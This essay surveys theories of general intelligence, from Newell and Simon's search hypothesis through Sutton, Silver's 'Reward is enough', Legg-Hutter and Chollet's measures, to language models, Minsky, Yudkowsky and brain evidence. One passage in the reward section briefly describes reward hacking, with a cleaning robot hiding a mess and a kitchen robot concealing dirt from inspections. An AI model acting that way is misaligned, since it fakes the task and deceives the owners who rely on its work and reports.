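Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), looked back on twenty years of writing programs that proved theorems, solved puzzles and played games. They thought that a machine must store and manipulate symbols to be generally intelligent, and that any such machine could be generally intelligent if it were large enough and properly organised. They also proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, that such a machine solves problems by generating candidate solutions and repeatedly modifying them until one passes a test.

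To state a problem in this way, we need a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. In chess, the test is checkmate and the generator lists legal moves. The difficulty is the number of candidates, because B options at every step give B^D different sequences of D steps. A program that considers 30 moves in each position and looks six moves ahead has 30^6, or 729 million, lines of play to examine. If it considers only the two most promising moves in each position, it has 2^6, or 64. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for picking out the promising moves.

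Sometimes a good heuristic removes the need to search. A program could solve AX + B = CX + D by trying one number after another. It could also subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C, which gives the answer without any wrong guesses. For this reason, Newell and Simon thought a system showed intelligence by using information in the problem to search less, not by how much it searched.

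Almost any problem with a recognisable solution can be framed as generating candidates and testing them, and the same few search techniques kept working in programs for logic, games and scheduling. This made search look sufficient, but a person usually had to frame the problem first, and a lot depends on the framing. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that tries arrangements of dominoes will search for a very long time. Someone who thinks about the colours can see at once that the dominoes can't cover the board. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain.

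Newell and Simon suggested that noticing the colours might itself be a search through ways of representing the problem, rather than ways of placing dominoes. They may be right, but such a search needs its own generator and test, and they acknowledged that researchers knew very little about how to construct them.

Their programs also lacked knowledge and perception. Newell and Simon estimated that a chess master recognises something like 50,000 patterns. Grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, whereas some programs of the time examined a million. Programs that had to recognise scenes, understand speech or steer a robot performed far worse than humans. Even if the master's patterns are the stored results of earlier searches, as a defender of search could say, a system needs learning to store what it finds and use it again elsewhere.

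Newell and Simon did not believe that search was enough. They wrote that no single elementary thing accounts for intelligence, just as no "vital principle" accounts for life.

### Search and learning

Newell and Simon also thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

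In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge into programs and ignoring the falling price of computation. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward. Built-in knowledge helps within the few years a project lasts, but the program then stops improving much, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. Sutton thinks two methods, search and learning, can make use of any amount of computation.

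He relies on four cases. In chess, programs that encoded human understanding of the game lost to programs that searched deeply. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, systems built in the 1970s around facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that estimated more from data. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

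Sutton's cases are real, but they relied more on human knowledge than he suggests. Deep Blue's designers later reported that its evaluation function, which judged how good a position was, recognised about 8,000 features of a chessboard. They had put in many of these by hand. Sutton also leaves out general methods that disappointed. In the 1970s, programs built on specialist knowledge, such as the chemistry program DENDRAL, did better in their own fields than general problem solvers. Sutton would probably answer that he expects such short-term successes. That answer is reasonable for DENDRAL, but it makes his thesis hard to refute, since any success of built-in knowledge may turn out to be temporary.

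The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people still supplied the ingenuity, only in different parts of the work. Convolutional networks, which had transformed image recognition, reuse the same detectors across the whole image. Their designers built this in because they knew an object can appear anywhere, and a network that had to learn this would need far more computation. People also choose the architecture (how the network's parts connect) and collect and label the training images. If designers leave something out, the network may never learn it. Brooks cites a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red, even in odd lighting.

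Sutton had already allowed for convolution, and later work suggests that designers can do without even that if they have enough data. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer on images, building in very little knowledge of how pictures work. It did worse than convolutional networks when they trained it on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on about 300 million. So built-in knowledge and data can partly replace each other. Brooks's complaint about cost still applies, because data and computation cost money. He points out that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20.

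Even if Sutton is right about all his cases, search and learning are methods, not capabilities. A program that searches might play chess, plan a delivery route or do nothing useful, depending on what it searches through and how it recognises a good result. What a learning program can do similarly depends on its data. Sutton's thesis is about the best way to produce capabilities, and it is compatible with there being a great many of them. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and concludes that we should build in only the methods for discovering them.

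### Reward

Two years later, Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed a single goal that might explain why a system has all its abilities. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, describe an agent that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. Part of each observation is a reward, a single number that measures immediate progress towards a goal. The agent tries to maximise a cumulative total, for example

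R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The argument has four steps:

1. A reward signal can represent a goal.
2. In a rich enough environment, an agent needs perception, memory, language and other abilities to get as much reward as possible.
3. An agent that maximises reward in such an environment therefore has those abilities.
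4. A powerful agent could learn to do this by trial and error.

The main example Silver and colleagues give is a squirrel whose only reward is freedom from hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about the location. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters little. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might first learn about beaches and tides, and eventually found a company to collect pebbles.

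If this is right, it also explains how the abilities come to work together. Earlier Go programs had separate routines for openings, tactics and endgames, and programmers had great difficulty combining them. DeepMind's AlphaZero received no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all these parts of the game together, because a good opening was one that led to more wins. The same algorithm also learned chess and shogi.

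**Whether one number can represent a goal.** Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising rewards produces intelligence, but think it requires several rewards rather than one. Suppose a squirrel must choose one of three woods, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for food and safety. A hawk would eat it in the first and it would starve in the second, so it should choose the third. But if its reward is a weighted average of food and safety, the third wood always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the squirrel choose the third.

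This is a good objection to weighted averages, but the reward could instead be the lower of the two scores, which is a single number and gives the right answer. Vamplew and colleagues also mention goals with strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using food only to break ties. No single number can represent these goals if safety and food vary continuously. But if both are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the reward can be 100 times safety plus food.

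*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, suppose a driver may keep left on every street or keep right on every street, but may not switch sides from street to street. If both permitted policies earn the maximum reward, then either side is a best choice on every street, so a driver who mixes them also earns the maximum. This limitation disappears if the reward can depend on what the driver did earlier, which the definition in *Reward is enough* allows.

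Silver and colleagues also distinguish their hypothesis from the claim that rewards can represent every goal. They need only one goal that requires all the abilities. Even if some goals have no good reward, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may still have to become intelligent.

Vamplew and colleagues also draw on evidence from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and sex, and the body has several signals for salt alone. Evolution may select only for reproductive success, but no animal has to represent that goal. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal its designer had in mind. The two sides could therefore agree that a squirrel has one goal when we describe it from outside and many signals inside. On that reading, reward explains what all the abilities are for but doesn't identify a single mechanism that produces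 them.

**Whether maximising reward requires the abilities.** In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objects that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The hypothesis also risks being circular, since almost any behaviour is optimal under some invented reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and claim that simple rewards are enough in complex environments.

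But bacteria also live in the natural world, and they reproduce extremely well without planning or language. Silver and colleagues can answer that every agent has limited equipment, and that a bacterium may do as well as its equipment permits. The abilities an agent needs then depend on its equipment as well as its environment and reward, so reward alone cannot explain why people can talk and bacteria can't. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation even as a framework for studying intelligence. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports Silver and colleagues' hypothesis but holds that a human-like agent still needs a minimal set of functional components, whether it learns them or its designers build them in.

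An ability can be necessary for maximum reward without any agent learning it in practice. Suppose a door has 30 on/off switches and opens for only one setting. An agent that is rewarded only when the door opens may have to try up to 2^30 settings, or about a billion. If it also gets a small reward for each correct switch, it can find the setting in about 30 trials. Opening the door maximises reward in both cases, but learning to open it is practical only with the extra rewards.

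Silver and colleagues call the step about learning a conjecture, separate from their main hypothesis. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledge that learning fails in some environments. They reply that the agent can learn from more than its reward. It can predict future rewards, build a model of how its actions change the world, and watch other agents. It can also start with useful knowledge, as a newborn gazelle does when it runs from a lion. This makes fast learning more plausible, but it also means that much of the agent's intelligence comes from its starting knowledge and learning algorithm rather than from reward alone.

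An agent may also find a way to get the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of clearing it up. The kitchen robot in *Reward is enough* might well do the same, because its reward is cleanliness as judged by occasional human inspections. This would be a serious problem for the robot's owner but a weak objection to the theory of intelligence, because a robot that can predict inspections and conceal dirt has some planning and social ability.

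### Intelligence as one quantity

Silver and colleagues think that one rich environment could produce general intelligence. Legg and Hutter, whose definition is the best-known reduction of intelligence to one quantity, consider all computable environments together. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and μ (mu) is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the result. Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated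 ones.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25, 2^(−4) = 0.0625 and 2^(−8) = 0.0039. An agent that succeeds completely in the 2-bit environment and fails in the others scores 0.25. One that succeeds completely only in the other two scores 0.0625 + 0.0039, or about 0.066. On this measure, the agent that succeeds in one very simple environment is almost four times as intelligent as the agent that succeeds in two more complex ones. The full definition has infinitely many environments, so no single simple environment has to dominate like this, but simpler environments still get more weight.

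The score also depends on the reference machine. A different machine might have built-in instructions that shorten the description of the 4-bit environment to 2 bits and that of the 8-bit one to 4, while the 2-bit environment now takes 8. The first agent would then score 0.0039 and the second 0.3125, which reverses their order. Program lengths on any two machines can differ only by a limited amount, because a fixed program can translate from one machine to the other. But a difference of six bits changes a weight by a factor of 64. Legg and Hutter's natural reply is to choose a simple reference machine with no odd built-in instructions. That would help, but "simple" again depends on what we compare the machine with. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum.

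Oldenburg and colleagues leave the weight of each environment in the formula unspecified. Pluralists would object to any choice of weights because they deny that there is a common scale.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) assesses the more general idea that intelligence is the ability to maximise reward. It rates this definition among the best for simplicity, but criticises it for encouraging a selfish and short-sighted picture of intelligence. The criticism about short-sightedness applies only to agents that care about just the next reward. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, an agent prefers a reward of 2 in five steps' time, which it values at 1.18, to a reward of 1 now.

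François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), has a different complaint about measuring intelligence by success. A developer can buy success at a task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so success alone does not show how well a system learns. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. The scope is the set of tasks that we care about. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it encounters in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the tasks differ from that preparation. Leaving out the averaging and some weights, the formula is roughly

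intelligence ≈ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs learn to play chess equally well and face equally unfamiliar positions. If one used 10 units of priors and experience in total and the other used 100, the first is ten times as intelligent in this respect. The person who runs a household plays worse chess than the winning chess program, but she may have learned the rules in an afternoon, so the two score very differently on this measure.

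Chollet's quantity is hard to calculate, even though its formula is simple. A developer would have to measure how much a system knew beforehand, in the same units as its experience, which is difficult for a network trained on much of the internet. Someone also has to choose the scope of tasks. Chollet chooses tasks that people can do with basic human knowledge of objects, numbers and space, and built the puzzle benchmark ARC on this principle. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on human tasks.

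### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that every learning method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally. People sometimes cite these results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, as proof that no single mechanism could be intelligent in general.

Suppose a learner finds out which of three mushrooms are poisonous and has to predict whether a fourth is. For every possible world in which the fourth is poisonous, there is another in which the first three are the same and the fourth is safe. If all these worlds count equally, any method of prediction is right half the time, whether the learner studies the mushrooms' colour or tosses a coin. Newell and Simon had similarly observed that nobody can search intelligently if the solutions are scattered at random.

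So no learner can do better than chance without some assumption about the world, and Sutton's "learning" must include one. But the assumption can be a general one, such as the preference for simple patterns that Legg and Hutter's weights express, rather than one specific to mushrooms, chess or language. Once simple environments count for more, some agents are better overall than others. Hutter has described an agent, AIXI, that would get the highest possible Υ. In effect, it combines search, learning and reward. It considers every program that could have produced its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and searches for the actions with the highest expected reward.

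No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it needs Kolmogorov complexities, which no program can compute in general. AIXI shows that a single method can be optimal, on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, when computation is unlimited. With limited computation, a system may need shortcuts that suit particular kinds of problem, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't determine how many.

### Large language models as a test

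Large language models are probably the best practical test of whether one objective can produce many capabilities. Their developers first train them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability p to each token that might come next. Its error is −log₂ p for the token that actually comes next, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of 1 bit and 1/1,024 gives an error of 10 bits. After each batch of text, the training software slightly adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average error.

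The case for prediction resembles the case for reward. Being able to multiply helps a model predict what follows "17 × 24 =", and understanding chess helps it predict the next move in the record of a game. Human text covers so much that a good enough predictor would need a wide range of abilities. Training models to predict text has produced impressive results. In 2021 Silver and colleagues thought prediction could not be enough, because it doesn't determine how an agent should act. This turned out to be less of an obstacle than they suggested. People also write about actions, so a model that predicts text can propose a plan or write the command that carries it out.

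But the objective needed the right data. A model trained to predict random letters would learn nothing useful, however large it was. Human writing contains traces of people's reasoning, translating and programming, and the model learns from these. Next-token prediction is therefore good evidence that one training objective can pass on many capabilities, but weaker evidence that one objective could have created them without people who already had them.

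Developers also no longer rely on prediction alone. They have long used people's ratings of answers to make models more helpful, and since late 2024 they have used much more reinforcement learning on problems where software can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. Most companies publish few details about their leading models, so DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 models is useful. DeepSeek took a model that had learned by predicting text and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7%.

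The improvement came from reward, but reward could hardly have worked without the earlier training. An untrained network chooses tokens more or less at random. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it will write a given ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. It has the same problem as the agent with the switches, but much worse. A model that already gets 15.6% of the problems right can learn from its correct answers. At least in this case, prediction solved the problem of learning speed that *Reward is enough* had left open.

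The systems that people used in 2025 and 2026 also have parts outside the model:

| Part of the system | What it adds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Knowledge and skills found in text | Learning from human data |
| Reinforcement learning | Better strategies for reaching a correct or useful result | Learning from rewards that developers choose |
| Search at answer time | Longer reasoning, or several attempts at one question | Partly learned, partly a procedure that developers write |
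| Tools | Exact calculation, current information, running code | Other software, which the model learns to use |
| Memory | Information from earlier work | A store that engineers build and the model reads |

Whether this is one mechanism, two or five depends on the level of description. Prediction and reinforcement learning are both learning, and making several attempts is a form of search, so Sutton could say that his two methods, search and learning, still cover most of it. Counting training objectives also gives two, but these are prediction and reward. An engineer who has to repair the system would also count the tools and the memory, because people wrote that software and it wasn't learned in training. Researchers can test whether the extra parts matter by removing them one at a time. DeepSeek's results show that reinforcement learning and repeated attempts each substantially improved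 performance in mathematics, but not that they help every capability as much.

### What Silver and Sutton propose now

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) still treat reinforcement learning as central. They credit language models with great breadth but think a system that imitates people is unlikely to go far beyond human ability. Their best example is AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, using software to check which were valid. However, AlphaProof still started from human proofs, and mathematics is unusual in that a machine can check every step.

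They also say that progress from human data alone is already slowing. Models have kept improving since they wrote this, but developers have also used more reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't refute their claim.

Silver and Sutton still think a single reward could arguably be enough for broad intelligence, but they now discuss the practical difficulty that people want to give an assistant many different goals. They suggest that a second neural network could choose the reward. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and change it if the user was later dissatisfied. They also want agents to learn continuously for months or years, and to plan with a model of how the world responds. We could still call the user's satisfaction the single overall reward, but the proposed design needs a learned reward, a model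 of the world, a planner and a long-lasting memory to work together.

Both men have since started companies. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver regards language models as fundamentally limited because their knowledge comes from people. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton's company works on continual learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also believes that an agent must keep updating what it has learned because the world is far more complex than any agent.

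A system that became broadly capable from experience, without any human text, would be much stronger evidence for Silver and Sutton's view than AlphaProof is. AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi without human games, but it had the exact rules and could play against itself millions of times. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind never progressed from simulated games to open-ended problems in the real world.

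## The argument that intelligence is a composite of many capacities

Even Silver and Sutton's latest design needs several parts to work together. Supporters of the composite view expect the same of every generally intelligent system. Their argument has three premises:

1. Competence across many domains requires several distinct functions, such as perceiving, remembering and planning.
2. None of these functions can do another's work at an acceptable cost.
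3. How well a system does across domains depends on how the functions interact, as well as on how good each one is.

If all three premises are true, no one or two of the functions amount to intelligence. The words "at an acceptable cost" in the second premise matter because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough time and storage. One function could therefore perform another's task in principle, but it might take centuries.

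### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known version of this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He thought a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, and that no agent is intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on other agents that start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on agents for finding a block, getting it and putting it in place. The child knows how to build towers, but Builder only switches on other agents.

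Minsky also suggested that such a mind can improve by gaining a manager for abilities it already has. If someone pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, a five-year-old will often say that there is now more water. A few years later, the same child says that the amount hasn't changed. Minsky suggested that the younger child can already compare heights, compare widths and remember that nobody added any water, but the agent for height usually determines the answer. The older child has gained a manager that, when height and width point to different answers, ignores both and relies on the memory of what happened. The child would then get better at the task without getting better at seeing or remembering, as we would expect from the third premise. But this was a guess, and Minsky did not test it against other explanations.

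In 2004 Minsky, Push Singh and Aaron Sloman argued that AI researchers should stop looking for one best method, because different methods suit problems with different causes. Statistics works well for deciding whether part of a picture is skin or cloud, since thousands of pixels each provide a little evidence. It works badly for checking a computer program, where one wrong bit can change everything, so they recommended logic for that. They wanted a machine to have many "ways to think", along with critics that detect when one is failing and switch to another. For example, a child who can't reach a block might first think about her own arm, then about whether the boy beside her could pass it. If he wants to keep it, she might think about which of her blocks he would take in exchange.

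Minsky and his colleagues put neural networks among the methods for problems with many small causes. That matching of methods to problems is now outdated, because neural networks also write and correct computer programs. The idea of combining methods has held up better, since an AI system that writes code usually also runs it and uses exact software tools to check for mistakes. Minsky's group also had no agreed list of parts. When they discussed these ideas with other researchers, Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum objected that it still wasn't clear what the components would be.

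### Yudkowsky and "physics envy"

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence in the way a few equations explain much of physics. He thought a mind was more like a body, whose parts do internal jobs and depend on one another. The heart, for example, is not specialised for hunting, but a hunter would die without one.

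He also had an evolutionary reason for paying little attention to differences between people. Suppose an eye needs five parts, each part depends on a different gene, and each gene is present in 20% of the population. If the genes are independent, only one person in 3,125 (0.2^5) has a working eye. Natural selection can't build an organ like this unless nearly everyone already has the genes for the earlier parts. So if intelligence depends on complicated machinery, nearly everyone should have the same machinery, and intelligence tests measure small variations in it. This strengthens the case against inferring a mechanism from the general factor. It doesn't show that the machinery is complicated, since everyone could also share simple machinery.

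Yudkowsky proposed five levels, each built on the one before. To illustrate them, he asked readers to imagine a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid, noticed that sharp glass is dangerous, and found that the edges had become smooth, all in less than a second.

| Level | What it consists of | Its part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Code, or neurons in people | Basic operations | Runs everything above it |
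| Sensory modalities | Systems such as vision, which can also produce mental images | Produces the picture of the bulb |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from experience | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | "Triangular light bulb" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts about a problem | Working out whether anyone would buy one |

Yudkowsky thought AI's most damaging mistake was to build the higher levels of intelligence without the lower ones. Researchers who didn't know how computers add might try to store the answer to every sum of two 32-bit numbers, which would take 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion. A computer chip doesn't need the table because it adds the numbers bit by bit. He thought programs that stored common sense as a list of facts had the same problem. They needed endless rules, such as "if X overtakes Y on the way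 from A to B, X is then nearer to B". A person can work this out by picturing the road.

This is a good argument for finding the right mechanism, but an odd one against simplicity, because the circuit that adds is far simpler than the table. It replaces 18 billion billion special cases with one small mechanism, the kind of discovery someone with physics envy hopes for.

Yudkowsky also underestimated how much a system can learn from text. He argued that if someone gave every word in a database of facts a random new name, nobody could work out which name had meant "hamburger", because the database contained no sensory experience. Language models trained only on text have since learned a good deal about the physical world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Meta's text-only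 Llama 2 models. It seems that a system can get some of what vision provides without having vision, though a defender of Yudkowsky can point out that the people who wrote the text had senses.

Yudkowsky later criticised the paper. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that he had thought he was opposing human-like designs for AI, but had described levels in human thinking and proposed no different ones for machines. When a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed this out soon after the draft appeared, Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. By 2008 he regarded that reply as an excuse, and compared it to thinking that a flying machine needs feathers.

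Yudkowsky's new starting point was the optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Natural selection does this without a mind. This definition comes close to reducing intelligence to one capability, but an optimiser can still have many parts. The one he sketched in 2008 had senses, a model of its actions' consequences, a ranking of outcomes and a way to act. He gave up the assumption that an AI should have the same levels as a person, and without it there is little reason to expect these particular five.

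### Cognitive synergy

*Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) gives a more specific reason why the parts should have to interact. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, thinks a general intelligence needs separate mechanisms for five types of memory: facts, procedures, sensory experiences and events, what deserves attention, and goals. Each mechanism creates new knowledge by combining what it already has, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Goertzel's principle of cognitive synergy is that the mechanisms must help each other when this happens.

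For example, suppose the household manager finds water on the kitchen floor and knows 1,000 facts that might be relevant. If explaining the leak takes a chain of four facts, there are 1,000^4, or a trillion, possible chains. Then she remembers that the drain blocked last winter after a day of heavy washing. Her attention turns to ten facts about drains and washing machines, which leaves only 10^4, or 10,000, chains. Newell and Simon would rightly call her memory a heuristic, but she got it by remembering an event, not by reasoning alone.

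DeepMind measured a similar effect in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that combined a neural network with search. The network alone had an Elo rating (the scale that chess players use) of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. With a gap that large, we would expect the weaker player to win about one game in 200,000. This strongly supports the third premise, at least in Go. But AlphaGo Zero needed only learning and search, the same two processes that Sutton thinks are enough, so interaction can matter a great deal even when there are few parts.

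### Evidence from brains

If a brain injury leaves someone able to do one task but not another, the second task may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which another patient can do the second task but not the first.

Brain damage can impair long-term memory while sparing short-term memory, and the reverse. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison could repeat a string of digits normally, but he forgot new events within minutes. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term memory. If long-term memory were just a harder version of short-term memory, K.F. would have lost it too.

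A double dissociation doesn't prove that each ability has its own part of the brain, though. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that had learned to read words. Damage to one set of connections mainly affected abstract words, and damage to another mainly affected concrete ones, even though both kinds of word relied on both sets to different degrees.

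Language is an important test of this argument because people often treat it as the basis of human reasoning. *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, 2024) reports that some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak or understand language, can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and work out what other people are thinking. In one study it cites, Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men had great difficulty using grammar to work out who did what to whom, but they could do calculations that depended on the order of the numbers or on brackets. Brain scans of healthy people are consistent with this, since the language areas respond very little during sums or logic puzzles.

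This is good evidence that adult reasoning doesn't take place in the language system. But the patients had used language for decades before their injuries, so their cases don't show whether a child could learn to reason equally well without language.

Other evidence favours a more unified view of intelligence. Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher (2013) scanned people doing seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and remembering locations, each in an easy and a hard version. The hard versions produced more activity in much the same frontal and parietal regions whatever the task, and neuroscientists call these regions the multiple-demand network. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that, among 80 people with brain damage, those with more damage to this network had lost more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The amount of damage elsewhere did not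 predict the loss.

A supporter of g could reasonably say that g comes from this network. The network does suggest that some parts of a composite matter more than others. But it isn't enough for intelligence, since someone who had it without perception or memory would have nothing to reason about. The network also fits Kovacs and Conway's theory, in which a few processes limit performance on nearly every test.

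Adam Hampshire and colleagues, in *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), asked whether the brain network linked to intelligence is a single system. They scanned 16 people doing 12 tests and found that tests of short-term memory activated one part of the network and tests of reasoning another. About 44,600 people took the same tests online, and their scores also produced separate components for short-term memory and reasoning, plus a verbal one. Hampshire and colleagues concluded that scores on different tests correlate because most tests use more than one of these systems, and that a general factor is not needed to explain the correlation.

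In a 2014 reply, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Beth Visser reanalysed the correlations and found that a model in which the three abilities were correlated and shared a general factor fitted better than one in which they were independent and each test drew on a mix of them. Richard Haier and colleagues also objected that 16 people were too few, and that Hampshire and colleagues had used a statistical method that forces the components to be uncorrelated. These criticisms seem right, so the study does not rule out a general factor. The scans are still modest evidence that the multiple-demand network has parts. The better fit of a model with a general factor can't show that the network lacks parts, because Thomson's model of many small elements would also produce a general factor.

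### Whether one capacity can do another's work

People often solve problems in ways we would not expect from a list of capacities. Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) studied children in India who had learned to do sums by picturing an abacus and moving the imaginary beads. The children could still calculate quite well while talking, which suggests that they were using visual imagery where most people use words. Adam Zeman and colleagues (2010) described a man, M.X., who lost the ability to form mental pictures but could still say whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Most people take longer when the angle is larger, as if they were turning the object in their minds, but M.X. did not, so he had probably found another method.

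Language models compensate too. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying large numbers can write a short program and have a computer run it. To multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, the model would have to calculate 100 single-digit products and add them correctly, whereas the program takes one line. But the model is using language to reach another component that does the exact calculation, so the whole system still has both functions.

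The abacus and M.X. are more serious problems for the second premise, because no outside tool is involved. They suggest that the premise is false for particular tasks and for some pairs of capacities. The premise holds up better for whole functions. Two years after his operation, Molaison had an above-average IQ of 112, but in the remaining 53 years of his life he never found a way to use his reasoning to replace the missing memory. Notes can help people with amnesia, but a notebook is again another store.

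Whether a system has enough resources for a replacement also depends on what else it has to do. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, says that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases with the same resources. That is probably true, and it gives designers a reason to add specialised parts. But computation keeps getting cheaper, as Sutton stressed, so a general method that was once too expensive to run may now be practical. The second premise therefore depends partly on the current price of computation, and could become less true.

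### Counting capacities

The first premise requires several distinct functions, so its supporters need a way to count them. They disagree even about memory. Goertzel distinguishes five kinds, while Voss, who thinks intelligence has a limited number of closely integrated components, requires only one coherent way of storing knowledge. Voss also thinks perception, action and thought are all forms of pattern processing, so his machine has several parts if we count functions but only one if we count kinds of processing.

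If we count every ability that can be damaged separately as its own capacity, we will end up with too many. This test separates short-term from long-term memory, because K.F.'s damage impaired the first and Molaison's the second. It also makes skills a third kind of memory, because Molaison got better at tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. However, some patients have trouble naming animals but not tools, and others the reverse, so we would soon have separate memories for animals, tools and vegetables. A computer can lose one file and keep the rest, and we wouldn't say it had a separate capacity for storing each file.

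We could instead count mechanisms. If two kinds of memory store and retrieve information by the same process, they are one capacity with different contents. This deals with the files, and probably with the animals and tools. However, the count depends on how much detail we include. Every form of human memory involves changes in the connections between neurons, so at that level there may be only one capacity. At a finer level there are at least two, because the hippocampus can store an event after a single experience, whereas a skill usually takes many repetitions.

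A third approach is to count as separate capacities whatever we would have to change separately. If improving a system's memory for facts also improves its memory for skills, an engineer can treat them as one capacity; otherwise, she has to improve each separately. This is probably the most useful rule for AI, but it gives different answers for different systems. A language model stores facts and skills in the same network, and the same training improves both. Its record of earlier conversations may be in a separate database, which an engineer can enlarge without retraining the model.

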